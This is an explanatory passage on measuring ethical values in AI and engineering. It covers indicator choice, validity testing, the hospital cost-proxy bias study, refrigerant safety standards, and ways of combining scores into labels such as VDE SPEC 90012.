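Martin and colleagues developed the model for an AI-assisted robot that emergency services send into areas with a possible radiological hazard. The best answer would mean that the robot's system gives the operator all the relevant information, doesn't push any of the options it suggests, and lets her choose an option of her own just as easily. The researchers then tried the model on a system that swaps faces in pictures, to see whether it would work in a very different setting.

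Martin and colleagues illustrate the difference with two hypothetical failures of the same criterion, fairness during development. In the first, the robot detects 50% of people of colour in the danger zone and 95% of everyone else. They argue that nobody should use such a robot, however well it does on other criteria. In the second, the face-swapping system gives worse results when one face belongs to a person of colour and the other to a white person. Martin and colleagues allow that good results on other criteria could reasonably offset this failure, because people use the system for private entertainment, as long as the low rating for non-discrimination is made public.

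The acceptable answer can vary between people as well as between products. The robot's operator must be able to interpret what the robot has detected, while a civilian in the danger zone mainly needs to know what the robot is for. Martin and colleagues suggest writing separate questions for the two. This is better than asking whether a system is "transparent" without saying to whom.

It is less clear whether the added level improves assessments. Both failures are thought experiments to which Martin and colleagues applied their own model, so they don't show whether two independent assessors would choose the same answers. The lower levels have also changed less than the upper ones. The criteria for accountability, for privacy, and for documenting data sets and the system's operation come largely from the 2022 specification, so a company that satisfied the old questions with paperwork could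 do so again.

Including well-being at the top level doesn't ensure that the levels below cover all of it. In the worked example, the rating for beneficence, the principle of doing good, depends on enhancing autonomy and on environmental flourishing, so it wouldn't necessarily change if neighbours stopped speaking to each other.

### What makes a good measure

A team using VCIO knows where to put an indicator but gets little help in choosing between two candidates. It can turn to decision analysis, which breaks difficult choices into parts. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, observe that people typically give too little thought to choosing measures. They set out five properties of a good measure. The examples of failure here come from the neighbourhood platform.

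| Property | What it requires | A measure that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | A given reading describes a clear outcome | "High activity", which could mean one thread with 200 replies or 100 threads with two each |
| Comprehensive | The measure covers the whole range of relevant outcomes | The share of questions with a reply, which treats a kind answer and an insult alike |
| Direct | It describes the outcome that people care about | Time spent in the app, as a measure of mutual help |
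| Operational | People can obtain the data and use it to make trade-offs | An hour-long interview with every resident each month |
| Understandable | People can grasp the readings and explain them to others | A "cohesion index" of 0.43 |

The properties can conflict. Asking newcomers whether they got help is more direct than counting replies, but it depends on newcomers answering. Trained readers could rate both kindness and insults, but the team would have to explain to residents what the grades mean.

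Keeney and Gregory also distinguish three types of measure. A natural measure is one that people already use and interpret in the same way, such as the number of injuries or a cost in euros. If there isn't one, the team can construct a scale and describe what each level means, as VCIO does with its graded answers. The third type is the proxy, which measures the outcome indirectly. A constructed scale, like a natural measure, can be direct. If residents care whether they can rely on a neighbour in an emergency, four carefully worded answers to that question describe the outcome more directly than an exact count of messages.

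A proxy also makes trade-offs harder. For example, to decide whether 100 more replies a week are worth a slower app, the team first has to judge how much help or trust the replies bring, and then what that help or trust is worth. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987) discusses Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's argument that such judgments make it complex to work out people's preferences over proxies.

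### When the available data decides

Keeney and Gregory are right to require that a measure be operational, since an indicator without data is useless. But the Impact Group acknowledges that the choice of indicators depends partly on available data, which disadvantages values that nobody has developed a measure for.

*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that metrics are more readily available for some criteria than for others. It marks counterfactual fairness, which concerns whether a decision would change if the person belonged to another group, as well researched with several technical metrics, and it marks safety and risk the same way. Societal impact and human control have no mark at all. An engineer who needs a measure quickly will therefore find several for fairness but nothing ready-made for a system's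 effect on a neighbourhood.

A value can also move down the levels as one framework succeeds another. Environmental sustainability was one of six values on the Impact Group's proposed label in 2020, but a criterion under fairness in the 2022 specification. In November 2025, MISSION KI, a project funded by the German government, published a voluntary standard for AI systems below the EU's high-risk threshold. According to the OECD's catalogue entry *MISSION KI*, the standard uses the VCIO levels and draws on the 2022 specification, among other sources. Environmental sustainability is not among its six quality dimensions or the criteria listed under them, although the European guidelines on which the standard also builds include societal and environmental well-being.

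Missing data may not be the reason for the gap. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), the standard is meant to help start-ups and smaller companies, which have few staff to spare, and to prepare them for the EU AI Act. Martin and colleagues found that the Act doesn't seem to make well-being obligatory, or at least doesn't operationalise it as an obligation. Whatever caused the gap, a company that follows the standard would have no reason to notice it, because it would have answered every question on the form.

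### A tree for the neighbourhood platform

The platform's team can now draw up a small tree for community well-being. Suppose it chooses three criteria:

| Criterion | Indicator | Observable | Type of measure | What decided the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer who asks for help gets it | Did the newcomer get what they needed? | Share who say yes when the app asks a week later | Natural | Importance |
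| Neighbours can rely on each other | Would a resident knock on a neighbour's door for help? | Four graded answers in a yearly postal survey | Constructed | Importance |
| Posts respect the people they discuss | Do users report posts as disrespectful? | Reports per 1,000 posts | Proxy | **Available data** |

The team changed the indicator in the first branch while working on it. The original indicator was whether a newcomer's first question got an answer, and in March, 64 of 100 did. Suppose that 52 of them got the answer within a day, and that 41 of the newcomers later said they had got what they needed. The team could report any of these figures under the same criterion. It chose the last because a reply like "Have you tried searching?" counts as an answer but doesn't help much. But some newcomers won't respond when the app asks them, and the team has to decide whether to count them as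 unhelped or leave them out.

The team had to construct a scale for the second branch. The survey goes to every household, so it also reaches residents who deleted the app or never installed it. The possible answers are "yes, and I have done so this year", "yes, several neighbours", "yes, one neighbour" and "no". Ranking the first answer highest was a disputable judgment, because a resident who hasn't needed help this year may trust her neighbours just as much as one who has.

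The team chose the third branch's indicator because the platform already had a "report" button, which only account holders can press. If residents post about the man in the bus shelter every week and nobody objects, the dashboard shows zero reports, its best possible reading. If some residents begin to feel uneasy and report the posts, the reading gets worse, although the neighbourhood may be becoming more considerate. As with phosphate in the lake, we can't tell from the number alone whether things have improved.

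Readers' judgments of the posts would be an indicator closer to the criterion. The team could pay two readers to grade 100 posts a month about people without accounts, on a scale from treating the person as a neighbour to humiliating them. It should write the scale with people who have been the subject of such posts, since residents who write them may consider "suspicious" a neutral description. This would cost money, and the readers would sometimes disagree.

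If the team can't afford the readers yet, it can keep the report count and note beside it that the data was cheaper and which indicator it would have preferred. To find indicators chosen this way, the team can go through the tree and ask which ones it would replace if all data cost the same. It would probably replace the report count but keep the newcomers' answers and the survey.

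## Testing whether an indicator captures the value

The neighbourhood platform's team chose its indicators by argument and has no evidence yet that they reflect the values. Jacobs and Wallach collected tests for this from political science, education and psychology, and adapted them for people who build software. The tests check whether a measure gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions (reliability) and whether it captures what it is meant to capture (validity).

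### Getting the same answer twice

Tim Clifford, a New York City middle school teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rates teachers by their pupils' test results. Jacobs and Wallach take this as a sign that the model has low reliability, since teachers seldom change that much in a year.

The platform's team could ask the same 50 residents twice, two weeks apart, its question about knocking on a neighbour's door. If many answers changed, the question would probably be unreliable, although some residents may have fallen out with their neighbours in the meantime. If the team used a language model to grade posts, it should also reword the instructions slightly and compare the grades. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) treats this sensitivity to wording as a reliability issue.

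A reliable measure can still be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Someone who adds five centimetres will probably add them again next time. In symbols,

reading = true value + systematic error + random error.

Averaging many readings reduces random error but not systematic error, so a bigger sample can't fix an indicator that measures the wrong thing.

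### Five questions about validity

The table applies the main kinds of validity to the team's weakest indicator, the number of posts that users report as disrespectful.

| Kind of validity | What a reviewer would ask | Applied to the report count |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the measure cover everything that matters about the value, and nothing else? | It misses any humiliating post that no account holder objects to |
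| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same value that have already passed such tests? | Do trained readers also give poor grades in months with many reports? |
| Discriminant | Does it follow something else that it shouldn't? | Do reports rise whenever two groups of residents are feuding? |
| Predictive | Does it predict things that the value should go along with and that nobody used to build it? | Do people whom residents discuss feel more welcome after months with few reports? |
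| Consequential | What happens to people once somebody acts on the numbers? | Would moderators who want a low count make the report button harder to find? |

Jacobs and Wallach add two more tests. Face validity means the results look plausible, which is necessary but proves little. Hypothesis validity means the results support what researchers already know about the construct, and some traditions merge it with predictive validity. Validity is a matter of degree, so none of the tests has a pass mark.

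Convergent validity, an indicator's agreement with other measures of the same thing, can easily mislead when those measures share a flaw. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It would probably agree well with another score based on arrests. But both would miss crimes that led to no arrest and include arrests of innocent people, so their agreement would give what Jacobs and Wallach call "a false sense of security".

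### An algorithm that predicted cost

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

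Researchers can rarely examine commercial software, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, and the patients' later health records. The main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. If a patient's risk score was above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically identified them for the programme. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

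At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. These replacements raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

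The gap came from what the algorithm predicted, which was a patient's medical costs in the coming year. It didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of risk scores, for example, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But a Black patient cost $1,801 a year less than a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the scores understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues link the lower spending to obstacles such as transport and work, to discrimination, and to lower trust in doctors.

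The researchers then trained three new algorithms in the same way, again without using race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients that each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the algorithm predicts | Share of this group who are Black | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
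| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

When the algorithm predicted illness instead of total cost, it identified more of the sick patients and fewer of the expensive ones, and the share of Black patients among those identified nearly doubled. That share was still well below the 46.5% in the simulation, which used patients' actual illnesses rather than predictions.

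Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers had the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

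The number of chronic conditions is also an indicator, and like cost, it can understate illness in patients who seldom see a doctor, since they have fewer diagnoses on file. If Black patients are diagnosed less often, the true gap in health is larger than the study found. The laboratory results make it unlikely that the gap comes only from how doctors record illness.

### Which test would have caught it

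A content validity review could have caught the problem before anyone wrote code. A reviewer would have asked what cost depends on besides need, and access to care is an obvious answer. Jacobs and Wallach also apply three other tests. The scores' discriminant validity is doubtful because they were implausibly related to race. Black Americans have worse health on average, yet few of the selected patients were Black. The scores fail the test of predictive validity because Black and White patients with the same predicted costs weren't equally healthy. They fail the test of consequential validity because the programme would widen an existing health gap.

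A convergent test might well have missed the gap between cost and medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including the one they studied, by how accurately each predicted cost. Agreement among such algorithms is weak evidence that any of them finds the sickest patients.

Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that the algorithm would have passed a conventional check of construct or predictive validity, because cost is a reliable and well-measured sign of how much care people use. They want reviewers to also ask whether the construct is the ethically right target.

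This holds only if the reviewer takes the construct to be use of care. The programme was for people with complex health needs, and cost fails the tests above as a measure of need. Still, Adebamowo and colleagues describe an easy mistake for reviewers to make. Cost and need are highly correlated across all patients, so a reviewer who never compared the groups would have seen a good result. Someone has to write down the construct before the test, then check the measure separately for the people it might fail.

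When an algorithm is trained on a poor proxy, giving it more data about each person can make it worse at predicting the outcome people care about, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where police patrol heavily. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, but is also more likely to be arrested again. An algorithm that uses their addresses will therefore predict arrests better and crimes worse. In general, extra information does harm when, after accounting for everything else in the algorithm's data, it is correlated in opposite directions with the proxy and with the outcome people want to predict.

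A small test can sometimes be enough to compare proxies. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that used a sample of 1,024 patients to choose the less biased outcome in the cost study's data. But the data already contained a count of chronic conditions, and the method can only compare outcomes that someone has recorded.

### Measuring temperature and measuring safety

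Obermeyer and colleagues could check cost against blood tests, but dignity has no comparable test. In 2015 Van de Poel and fellow philosopher Peter Kroes argued that this lack of a test distinguishes measuring a value from measuring a physical quantity.

One of their examples is a mercury thermometer. It shows the temperature of a large amount of water, but in a single drop it shows roughly the temperature of the surroundings, because the drop holds too little heat to warm the mercury. A physicist can explain this failure using the theory of heat and check the reading with an instrument that works on another principle. Well-tested laws also connect temperature with pressure and volume, so a bad thermometer eventually gives a result that conflicts with them.

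Moral values are not part of such a network. No tested law relates safety to flammability, so nobody can discover from a failed prediction that flammability was the wrong measure of safety. People therefore have to make a second-order judgment about how to measure safety. Kroes and Van de Poel conclude that the need for such judgments seriously undermines any claim to measure values objectively.

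They illustrate the argument with refrigerants, the fluids that carry heat out of a fridge. People want these to be safe, healthy and environmentally sustainable, and engineers have measures for all three:

| Value | Common measure | A judgment that the measure requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Flammability class of the fluid: 1, 2L, 2 or 3 | Whether to assess the fluid itself or the chance of a fire in a real kitchen |
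| Health | Toxicity class of the fluid: A or B | Whether brief exposure during a leak or years of exposure at work matters more |
| Environmental sustainability | Ozone depletion and global warming potential | Over how many years to count the warming, and whether to include the fridge's electricity use |

Kroes and Van de Poel accept that different laboratories can measure these properties accurately and get the same figures. They think the real difficulty is validity, which is whether those figures measure safety, health or sustainability.

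Isobutane shows how much the choice of safety indicator matters. According to the supporting information to *Finding non-fluorinated alternatives to fluorinated gases used as refrigerants*, it does not damage the ozone layer and has a global warming potential of 0.006, compared with 1 for carbon dioxide. It is in the most flammable class, but household fridges have used it widely since 1993, and the same document describes it as safe for that use. A designer who equates safety with a low flammability class would therefore reject a refrigerant that might be acceptable if judged by fires in real kitchens.

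In *Making Buildings Green and Safe*, Colbourne (2026) makes a similar comparison for air conditioners and heat pumps that use flammable hydrocarbons. He puts the risk of a fire from leaking refrigerant at far below 1 in 10 million a year. About 1 in 100,000 British fridges catch fire each year for any reason. Colbourne is an industry consultant who argues for wider use of hydrocarbons. But even someone who trusts his figures has to decide whether they or the refrigerant's flammability class better measure safety.

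Physicists also make second-order judgments, for example about when a theory is well enough tested, so the contrast with physics is less sharp than it first seems. Kroes and Van de Poel acknowledge this but say these judgments don't generally undermine physical measurement. They set aside the question of why. The reason is probably that the network of physical laws exposes bad judgments. If so, bad judgments should be easier to detect for some values than for others. Medical need is connected with blood pressure, kidney function and survival, and these connections helped researchers show that cost was a bad measure of it. Researchers know much less about what should correlate with dignity or belonging.

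### Who writes the standard

Kroes and Van de Poel argue that the choice of how to measure a value needn't be arbitrary, even if it depends on judgment, because engineers can use technical codes and standards instead of each inventing their own measure. One example is the set of refrigerant classes published by ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Standards can help a profession reach a reasoned consensus about how to measure a value, and everyone can then read the rules, apply them in the same way and object to them.

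This is a good answer to the charge that the choice is arbitrary, but whether the choice is fair depends on who takes part in making it. *In Brief*, an information sheet from the refrigerant industry, explains that the supplier of a refrigerant generally produces the safety data and submits it to the standards committees for review. Danfoss' *Safety standards and building regulations* states that the company, which makes cooling equipment, works in the groups that develop several of these standards. Colbourne believes the process lets dominant companies introduce the rules they prefer, since taking part is expensive and only those with a strong interest do so consistently.

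Companies know their products, so a committee without them would probably make more technical mistakes. But a tenant who will live with the air conditioner, or a person whose summers will be hotter because of it, is unlikely to attend the meetings.

Even a sincere consensus can leave out a value. Early refrigerants caused accidents because they were flammable or toxic. According to Danfoss' *7 forces model*, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) solved these problems, and nobody considered their environmental risks until the 1970s. A committee in 1960 could have used accurate, reproducible measures and agreed unanimously that CFCs were excellent, but it would not have measured their effect on the ozone layer.

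Committees can add a value to a standard later. The draft European standard described in iTeh Standards' *prEN 378-5* covers environmental considerations as well as toxicity and flammability. But older rules can limit action on a newly recognised value. According to ASHRAE's *Refrigerants and Their Responsible Use* (2026), many refrigerants that warm the climate less are mildly flammable, so authorities have to update building codes before people can use them more widely. Adding a value also doesn't settle how much it should count. ASHRAE's position document of the same name notes that it is difficult to compare the harm from leaking a mildly toxic fluid that doesn't warm the climate with the harm from leaking a non-toxic one that does.

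Kroes and Van de Poel do not settle when a consensus is justified, but they suggest the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral outlooks support the same arrangement, each for their own reasons. An agreement among manufacturers would not qualify. A standard for respect in neighbourhood posts would have the same problem if only account holders wrote it. Two towns could apply it and get the same grades, and both would overlook the man in the bus shelter.

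### What people see in the same post

A standard also needs people to apply it in roughly the same way. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Americans see the same values in posts from X. It used a later version of Schwartz's theory with 19 values, such as caring, humility and achievement. After a short training and a test of whether they understood the values, 1,079 people each read 30 posts and rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. This gave 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts.

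People who rated the same post showed low agreement on how to rank the 19 values. Epstein and colleagues compared two people's rankings at a time, using a score where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average score was 0.201, and it rose to 0.260 when they compared each person with the average of everyone else who had rated the post.

In one example, two raters reasonably disagreed about a post in which a professional footballer publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One saw caring and dependability, because "it's important to thank those who inspire us", while the other thought the post was about the player's success.

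Epstein and colleagues point out that the measure somewhat exaggerates disagreement. If two people each see a single value in a post but choose different ones, their score is slightly below zero, although they agree that 17 of the 19 values are absent. If either person sees no values, the score can't be calculated, so even perfect agreement that a post expresses none doesn't count. The figures are more useful for comparing methods than for judging how much people agree.

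The researchers then built a classifier, a program that assigns ratings, and adapted it to each person:

1. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people had agreed relatively well.
2. In a separate study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts. From these the researchers picked 25 questions whose answers best revealed how people differ, each asking how strongly a certain post reflects a certain value.
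3. Every participant in the main study answered the 25 questions.
4. For each value, a statistical model combined GPT-4o's rating of a new post with the person's 25 answers to predict how that person would rate the post.

| Whose ratings are compared with one person's | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
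| GPT-4o trained on average ratings | 0.294 |
| The personalised classifier | 0.334 |

People therefore agreed with the personalised classifier more than with each other. Learning what people have in common raised agreement by 0.129 over the untrained model, and adapting to the individual added another 0.040.

### A bad measure or a plural value

Epstein and colleagues argue that people's different readings are meaningful and that many posts have no single correct rating. They have some evidence, since training didn't remove the disagreement and people's other answers partly predicted it. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value also predicted how readily they saw it in posts. Predictable differences aren't random error, but they may still be mistakes. For example, a rater who prizes achievement may overlook the gratitude in the footballer's post.

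Low agreement between people is also what careless or uncertain rating would produce. The way to tell these apart is to have the same people rate the same posts again, as in the study of kidney patients. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out a correction that shows why. If everyone is equally consistent, then roughly

agreement between people = agreement between their settled views × each person's agreement with themselves.

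Suppose different people's ratings agree at 0.2. The formula, which is only approximate for rankings like these, estimates how closely their settled views agree. If each person's two ratings of the same post agree at only 0.25, the estimate is 0.8, and the researchers mainly need a better questionnaire. If the two ratings agree at 0.8, the estimate is only 0.25, and a better questionnaire won't bring people's answers much closer together.

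Sometimes people disagree even though everyone accepts the data. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. An invented example shows how both can be right:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
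| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Labelled high risk but don't reoffend | 10 | 4 |

In both groups, 80% of those labelled high risk reoffend, and the label misses 20% of reoffenders. But among people who don't reoffend, it wrongly falls on 10 of 50 in group A (20%) and 4 of 80 in group B (5%). When reoffending rates differ, a score whose high-risk labels are sometimes right and sometimes wrong can't make all three figures equal across the groups. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides hold different ideas of fairness, and that putting the dispute in mathematical terms hides from the people affected that a choice between values is being made.

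The platform's team could meet the same problem when two readers grade a post about a "strange man" at the bus stop, and one finds it neutral and the other humiliating. The team can have both grade it again a few weeks later, and ask for their reasons if they stand by their grades. Perhaps one was judging what the writer meant and the other how the man would feel if he read it. Clearer instructions would help in that case. If they understand the question in the same way and still disagree, an average grade of "slightly disrespectful" would represent neither view, and the team has to decide whose view should count.

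A personalised classifier would spare the team that decision by grading posts the way each resident would. This works for a resident who wants more posts that she finds caring, but not for a criterion meant to protect the man at the bus stop, because residents who see nothing wrong with the post would still see it in their feeds.

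## Combining indicators and choosing an evaluation method

A team can measure a value well and still lose it when combining the results. Suppose the neighbourhood platform's engineers have tested two new designs and scored each from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on three values. One is accessibility, which here means that residents with disabilities can use the platform.

| Design | Privacy | Accessibility | Community |
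|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 |

X averages 3.67 and Y averages 3, so X looks better. Even if all the scores come from sound indicators, someone who sees only the averages can't tell that X has the worst possible score on community.

### Four rules for the same scores

Taking the average is only one way to compare the designs, and other rules lead to other results.

| Rule | Result | What it assumes about trading values |
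|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with equal weights | X wins, 3.67 to 3 | A point gained on any value makes up for a point lost on another |
| Minimum score | Y wins, 3 to 1 | Nothing makes up for a bad score on the weakest value |
| Threshold, with a floor of 2 for every value | Y wins, because X falls below the floor | Values can make up for each other above the floor but not below it |
| Side-by-side profile | No winner | The reader decides what to trade |

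The team could also give the values unequal weights. If community has weight *w* and the other two values share the rest, then

score of X = 5 × (1 − *w*) + 1 × *w* = 5 − 4*w*

score of Y = 3

Y wins only when *w* is more than one half, so that community counts for more than privacy and accessibility together. If residents think community is the most important of the three and give it a weight of 40%, X still wins by 3.4 to 3.

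Leaving community out has the same effect on the ranking as setting *w* to zero, but is harder to notice. X then scores 5 and 5 against 3 and 3, so it is better on everything in the table and there seems to be nothing to discuss. If community had a weight of 5%, a reader could at least see that and object.

The other rules have weaknesses too. The minimum rule ignores everything except the worst score, so it would prefer Y even to a design with 5, 5 and 2.9. It also works only if a 3 on privacy is as good as a 3 on community, since otherwise the scores can't be compared to find the lowest. A floor avoids this problem because the team can set it separately for each value, but the result depends on where the floor is. A floor of 1 admits both designs and a floor of 4 admits neither. A profile shows every score, but somebody still has to choose a design, and may do so without explaining how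 they weighed the values.

A single number is easier to read than a profile, so many organisations publish composite indexes. The OECD, which publishes some itself, warns that people "easily and often" misinterpret them because it is unclear how they are put together.

### What a weight means

People usually read a weight as a statement of how important something is. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, show that in a weighted sum it is really an exchange rate. If a design loses one point on community, it needs

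(weight of community) / (weight of privacy)

extra points on privacy to keep the same total. This rate depends on the units as well as on what people care about. In one of their examples, an index of sustainability lets €100 million of gross domestic product (GDP) make up for a loss of one percentage point of protected species. In a country of a million people, that is €100 per person. If the index switches to GDP per person, the weight of species relative to GDP has to change from 100,000,000 to 100 to keep the same exchange rate, although nobody has changed their mind about species.

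Putting the scores on a common scale doesn't solve the problem. A popular method expresses each score as a percentage of the best one in the comparison. For the platform, this gives X 100, 100 and 33, and Y 60, 60 and 100. With a weight of 40% for community and 30% for each of the others, Y wins 76 to 73, although the same weights favoured X when the team used the original scores.

Munda and Nardo recommend finding the weights by asking about trade-offs. The team could start from Y and ask residents how much privacy would have to improve to make up for a drop in community from 3 to 2. If they say two points, and give the same answer for accessibility, then community gets a weight of one half and the others get a quarter each. X and Y tie at those weights. But this method needs exact scores and consistent answers, and the experiments on preference reversals suggest that people's answers might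 change if the team asked the question differently.

Munda and Nardo recommend a different rule for those who want weights to express importance. It compares the designs on one value at a time and adds up the weights of the values on which each design wins. With equal weights, X wins by two values to one. The rule's disadvantage is that it ignores the size of the differences. X would also win with scores of 3.1, 3.1 and 1, although it would then be hardly better than Y on two values and much worse on the third.

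### How VDE SPEC 90012 scores a system

The 2022 specification by Hauschke and Hildebrandt, VDE SPEC 90012, combines two of these rules. It averages the results within each value and then shows the values side by side. An assessor proceeds as follows:

1. For each indicator, she picks an answer from A (0 points) to G (6 points). If the system has several parts, such as two data sets, the worst one determines the grade.
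2. She averages the points for the indicators under each criterion and rounds the result to a whole number, which gives the criterion's grade. An A and a B average 0.5, which rounds up to 1, so the criterion gets a B.
3. She averages the criteria in the same way to get a grade for the value. All criteria count equally.

Transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability each get their own letter, and the specification doesn't combine them into an overall grade.

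An "anchor" indicator can override the average within a criterion. A G on a negative anchor gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a positive anchor gives it an A. The specification's tables mark no negative anchors and one positive anchor, which measures how anonymous the data is. If the developer can justify the claim that the data contains nothing personal, the criterion for protecting personal data gets an A, even if they have done nothing to prevent attacks. This is reasonable because an attacker would find no personal data to steal.

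However, averaging the criteria for a value can hide a very bad score on one of them. One of the three privacy criteria consists of a single question, whether the organisation complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If the answer is no and the other two criteria get an A, privacy scores (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2 points, which is a C. Making the question a negative anchor wouldn't help, because anchors work only within a criterion and this one already has a G. Hauschke and Hildebrandt leave minimum levels to companies, users and public bodies, so a C doesn't mean that the system is acceptable. But a buyer who sees only the C can't tell that the organisation is breaking the law.

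The assessor can leave out "skippable" indicators that don't apply, and these don't count towards the average. One such indicator is whether people who don't use the system can review and correct the data it has collected about them. The platform's team could skip it by deciding that posts about the man in the bus shelter weren't data of this kind, whereas an honest answer might add six points to the total for that criterion.

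### What a buyer can conclude from the label

The letters come from an earlier proposal by the AI Ethics Impact Group for a label like the energy label on a fridge. An AI system would get a letter from A to G for each of six values. Within each value, the group recommended minimum requirements, whereas the 2022 specification uses averages. The group compared averages to school marks, where a B in one test makes up for a D in another, and minimum requirements to water quality ratings, where a bad phosphate level lowers the rating whatever the salt level is. It argued that all the indicators are necessary. For example, checking a system for bias achieves nothing if the developer doesn't then address the bias. One drawback of minimum requirements is that a company has little reason to improve an indicator that is already above the minimum, so the group suggested adding a plus sign to reward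 further improvement.

A buyer can use such a label to compare products on one value at a time, or to exclude every product rated below B for privacy. If one product is better on privacy and another on transparency, the label shows this, and the buyer can decide which matters more.

The label doesn't show whether a product is suitable for a particular use. In one of the group's examples, a system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend gets the same label if a court uses it in parole hearings or a support service uses it to plan a person's return to society. The group therefore wants a separate assessment of how much harm the system could do in its setting and how much people depend on its decisions. This assessment sorts uses into five classes, from the lowest, which needs no ethical requirements, to the highest, where nobody should use an algorithmic system.

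If the letters are averages, a buyer also can't tell how a product scored on each criterion. A product with a C for privacy may have a C on every criterion, or it may be the one that violates the GDPR. In the 2022 specification, environmental sustainability is one of three criteria for fairness, so a product with a G for sustainability can still get a C for fairness if it gets an A on the other two. Community well-being has no letter in either scheme, so a buyer who compared designs X and Y by their labels would see that X was better on privacy but learn nothing about its effect on neighbours.

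Newer versions partly fill this gap. The IEEE Standards Association (2024) announced a joint specification, based on VDE SPEC 90012 and two other schemes, in which "social and environmental well-being" is one of six graded principles. The IEEE working group turning this into a standard approved a first draft in April 2026. The draft has seven separate scores, including one for well-being, and is meant to be the basis for a rating service and certification. But social and environmental well-being still share a score, so a buyer may not be able to tell whether a good result reflects trust between neighbours or an efficient data centre.

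The voluntary MISSION KI standard takes the threshold approach. AI systems with limited risk otherwise face only transparency requirements under the EU AI Act (VDE, 2025). According to the OECD catalogue, a company first decides whether its system's need for protection is high, moderate or low on each criterion. It then grades the system from A to D on each one, and the system passes only if every grade meets the level required for that need, such as an A for a high need. A good result on one criterion therefore can't make up for a bad one on another, as it could in an average.

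A value can still drop out in the first step, because the company can declare most values wholly or partly inapplicable under defined conditions. The catalogue gives the example of an AI system that optimises power distribution, where non-discrimination matters less because the decisions depend on technical parameters. That may be true in normal operation, but in a shortage the system might determine which districts lose power first. The American hospital algorithm showed that a technical-looking quantity such as cost can disadvantage a group of people.

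### Values without a common scale

A weighted sum requires that people can compare a gain on one value with a loss on another. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) dispute that people can do this, even for everyday decisions. In one of their examples, a university chooses between two job candidates. The first has an h-index (a score based on citations) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The university can tell who is better at research and who is better at teaching, but Walasek and Brown argue that it can't tell whether a 22-point lead in h-index outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching, because there is no common scale for measuring both.

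Walasek and Brown accept trade-offs between qualities that serve the same purpose. Being outgoing and being conscientious may both make someone a better teacher, so a candidate can make up for less of one with more of the other. On the platform, quick replies and kind replies both help newcomers, so the team could reasonably combine them into one score for help. Combining help with privacy is the kind of step they reject.

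They admit that proving no common scale exists is difficult, but argue that people's behaviour makes more sense without one. For example, how much people pay to avoid pain depends strongly on how much money they have, which would be surprising if they could convert pain and money into the same units. They also confine their argument to individuals' everyday choices, such as between cameras or apartments, and don't discuss human dignity or clean air. Those may be harder to compare than features of an apartment, but the article doesn't show this.

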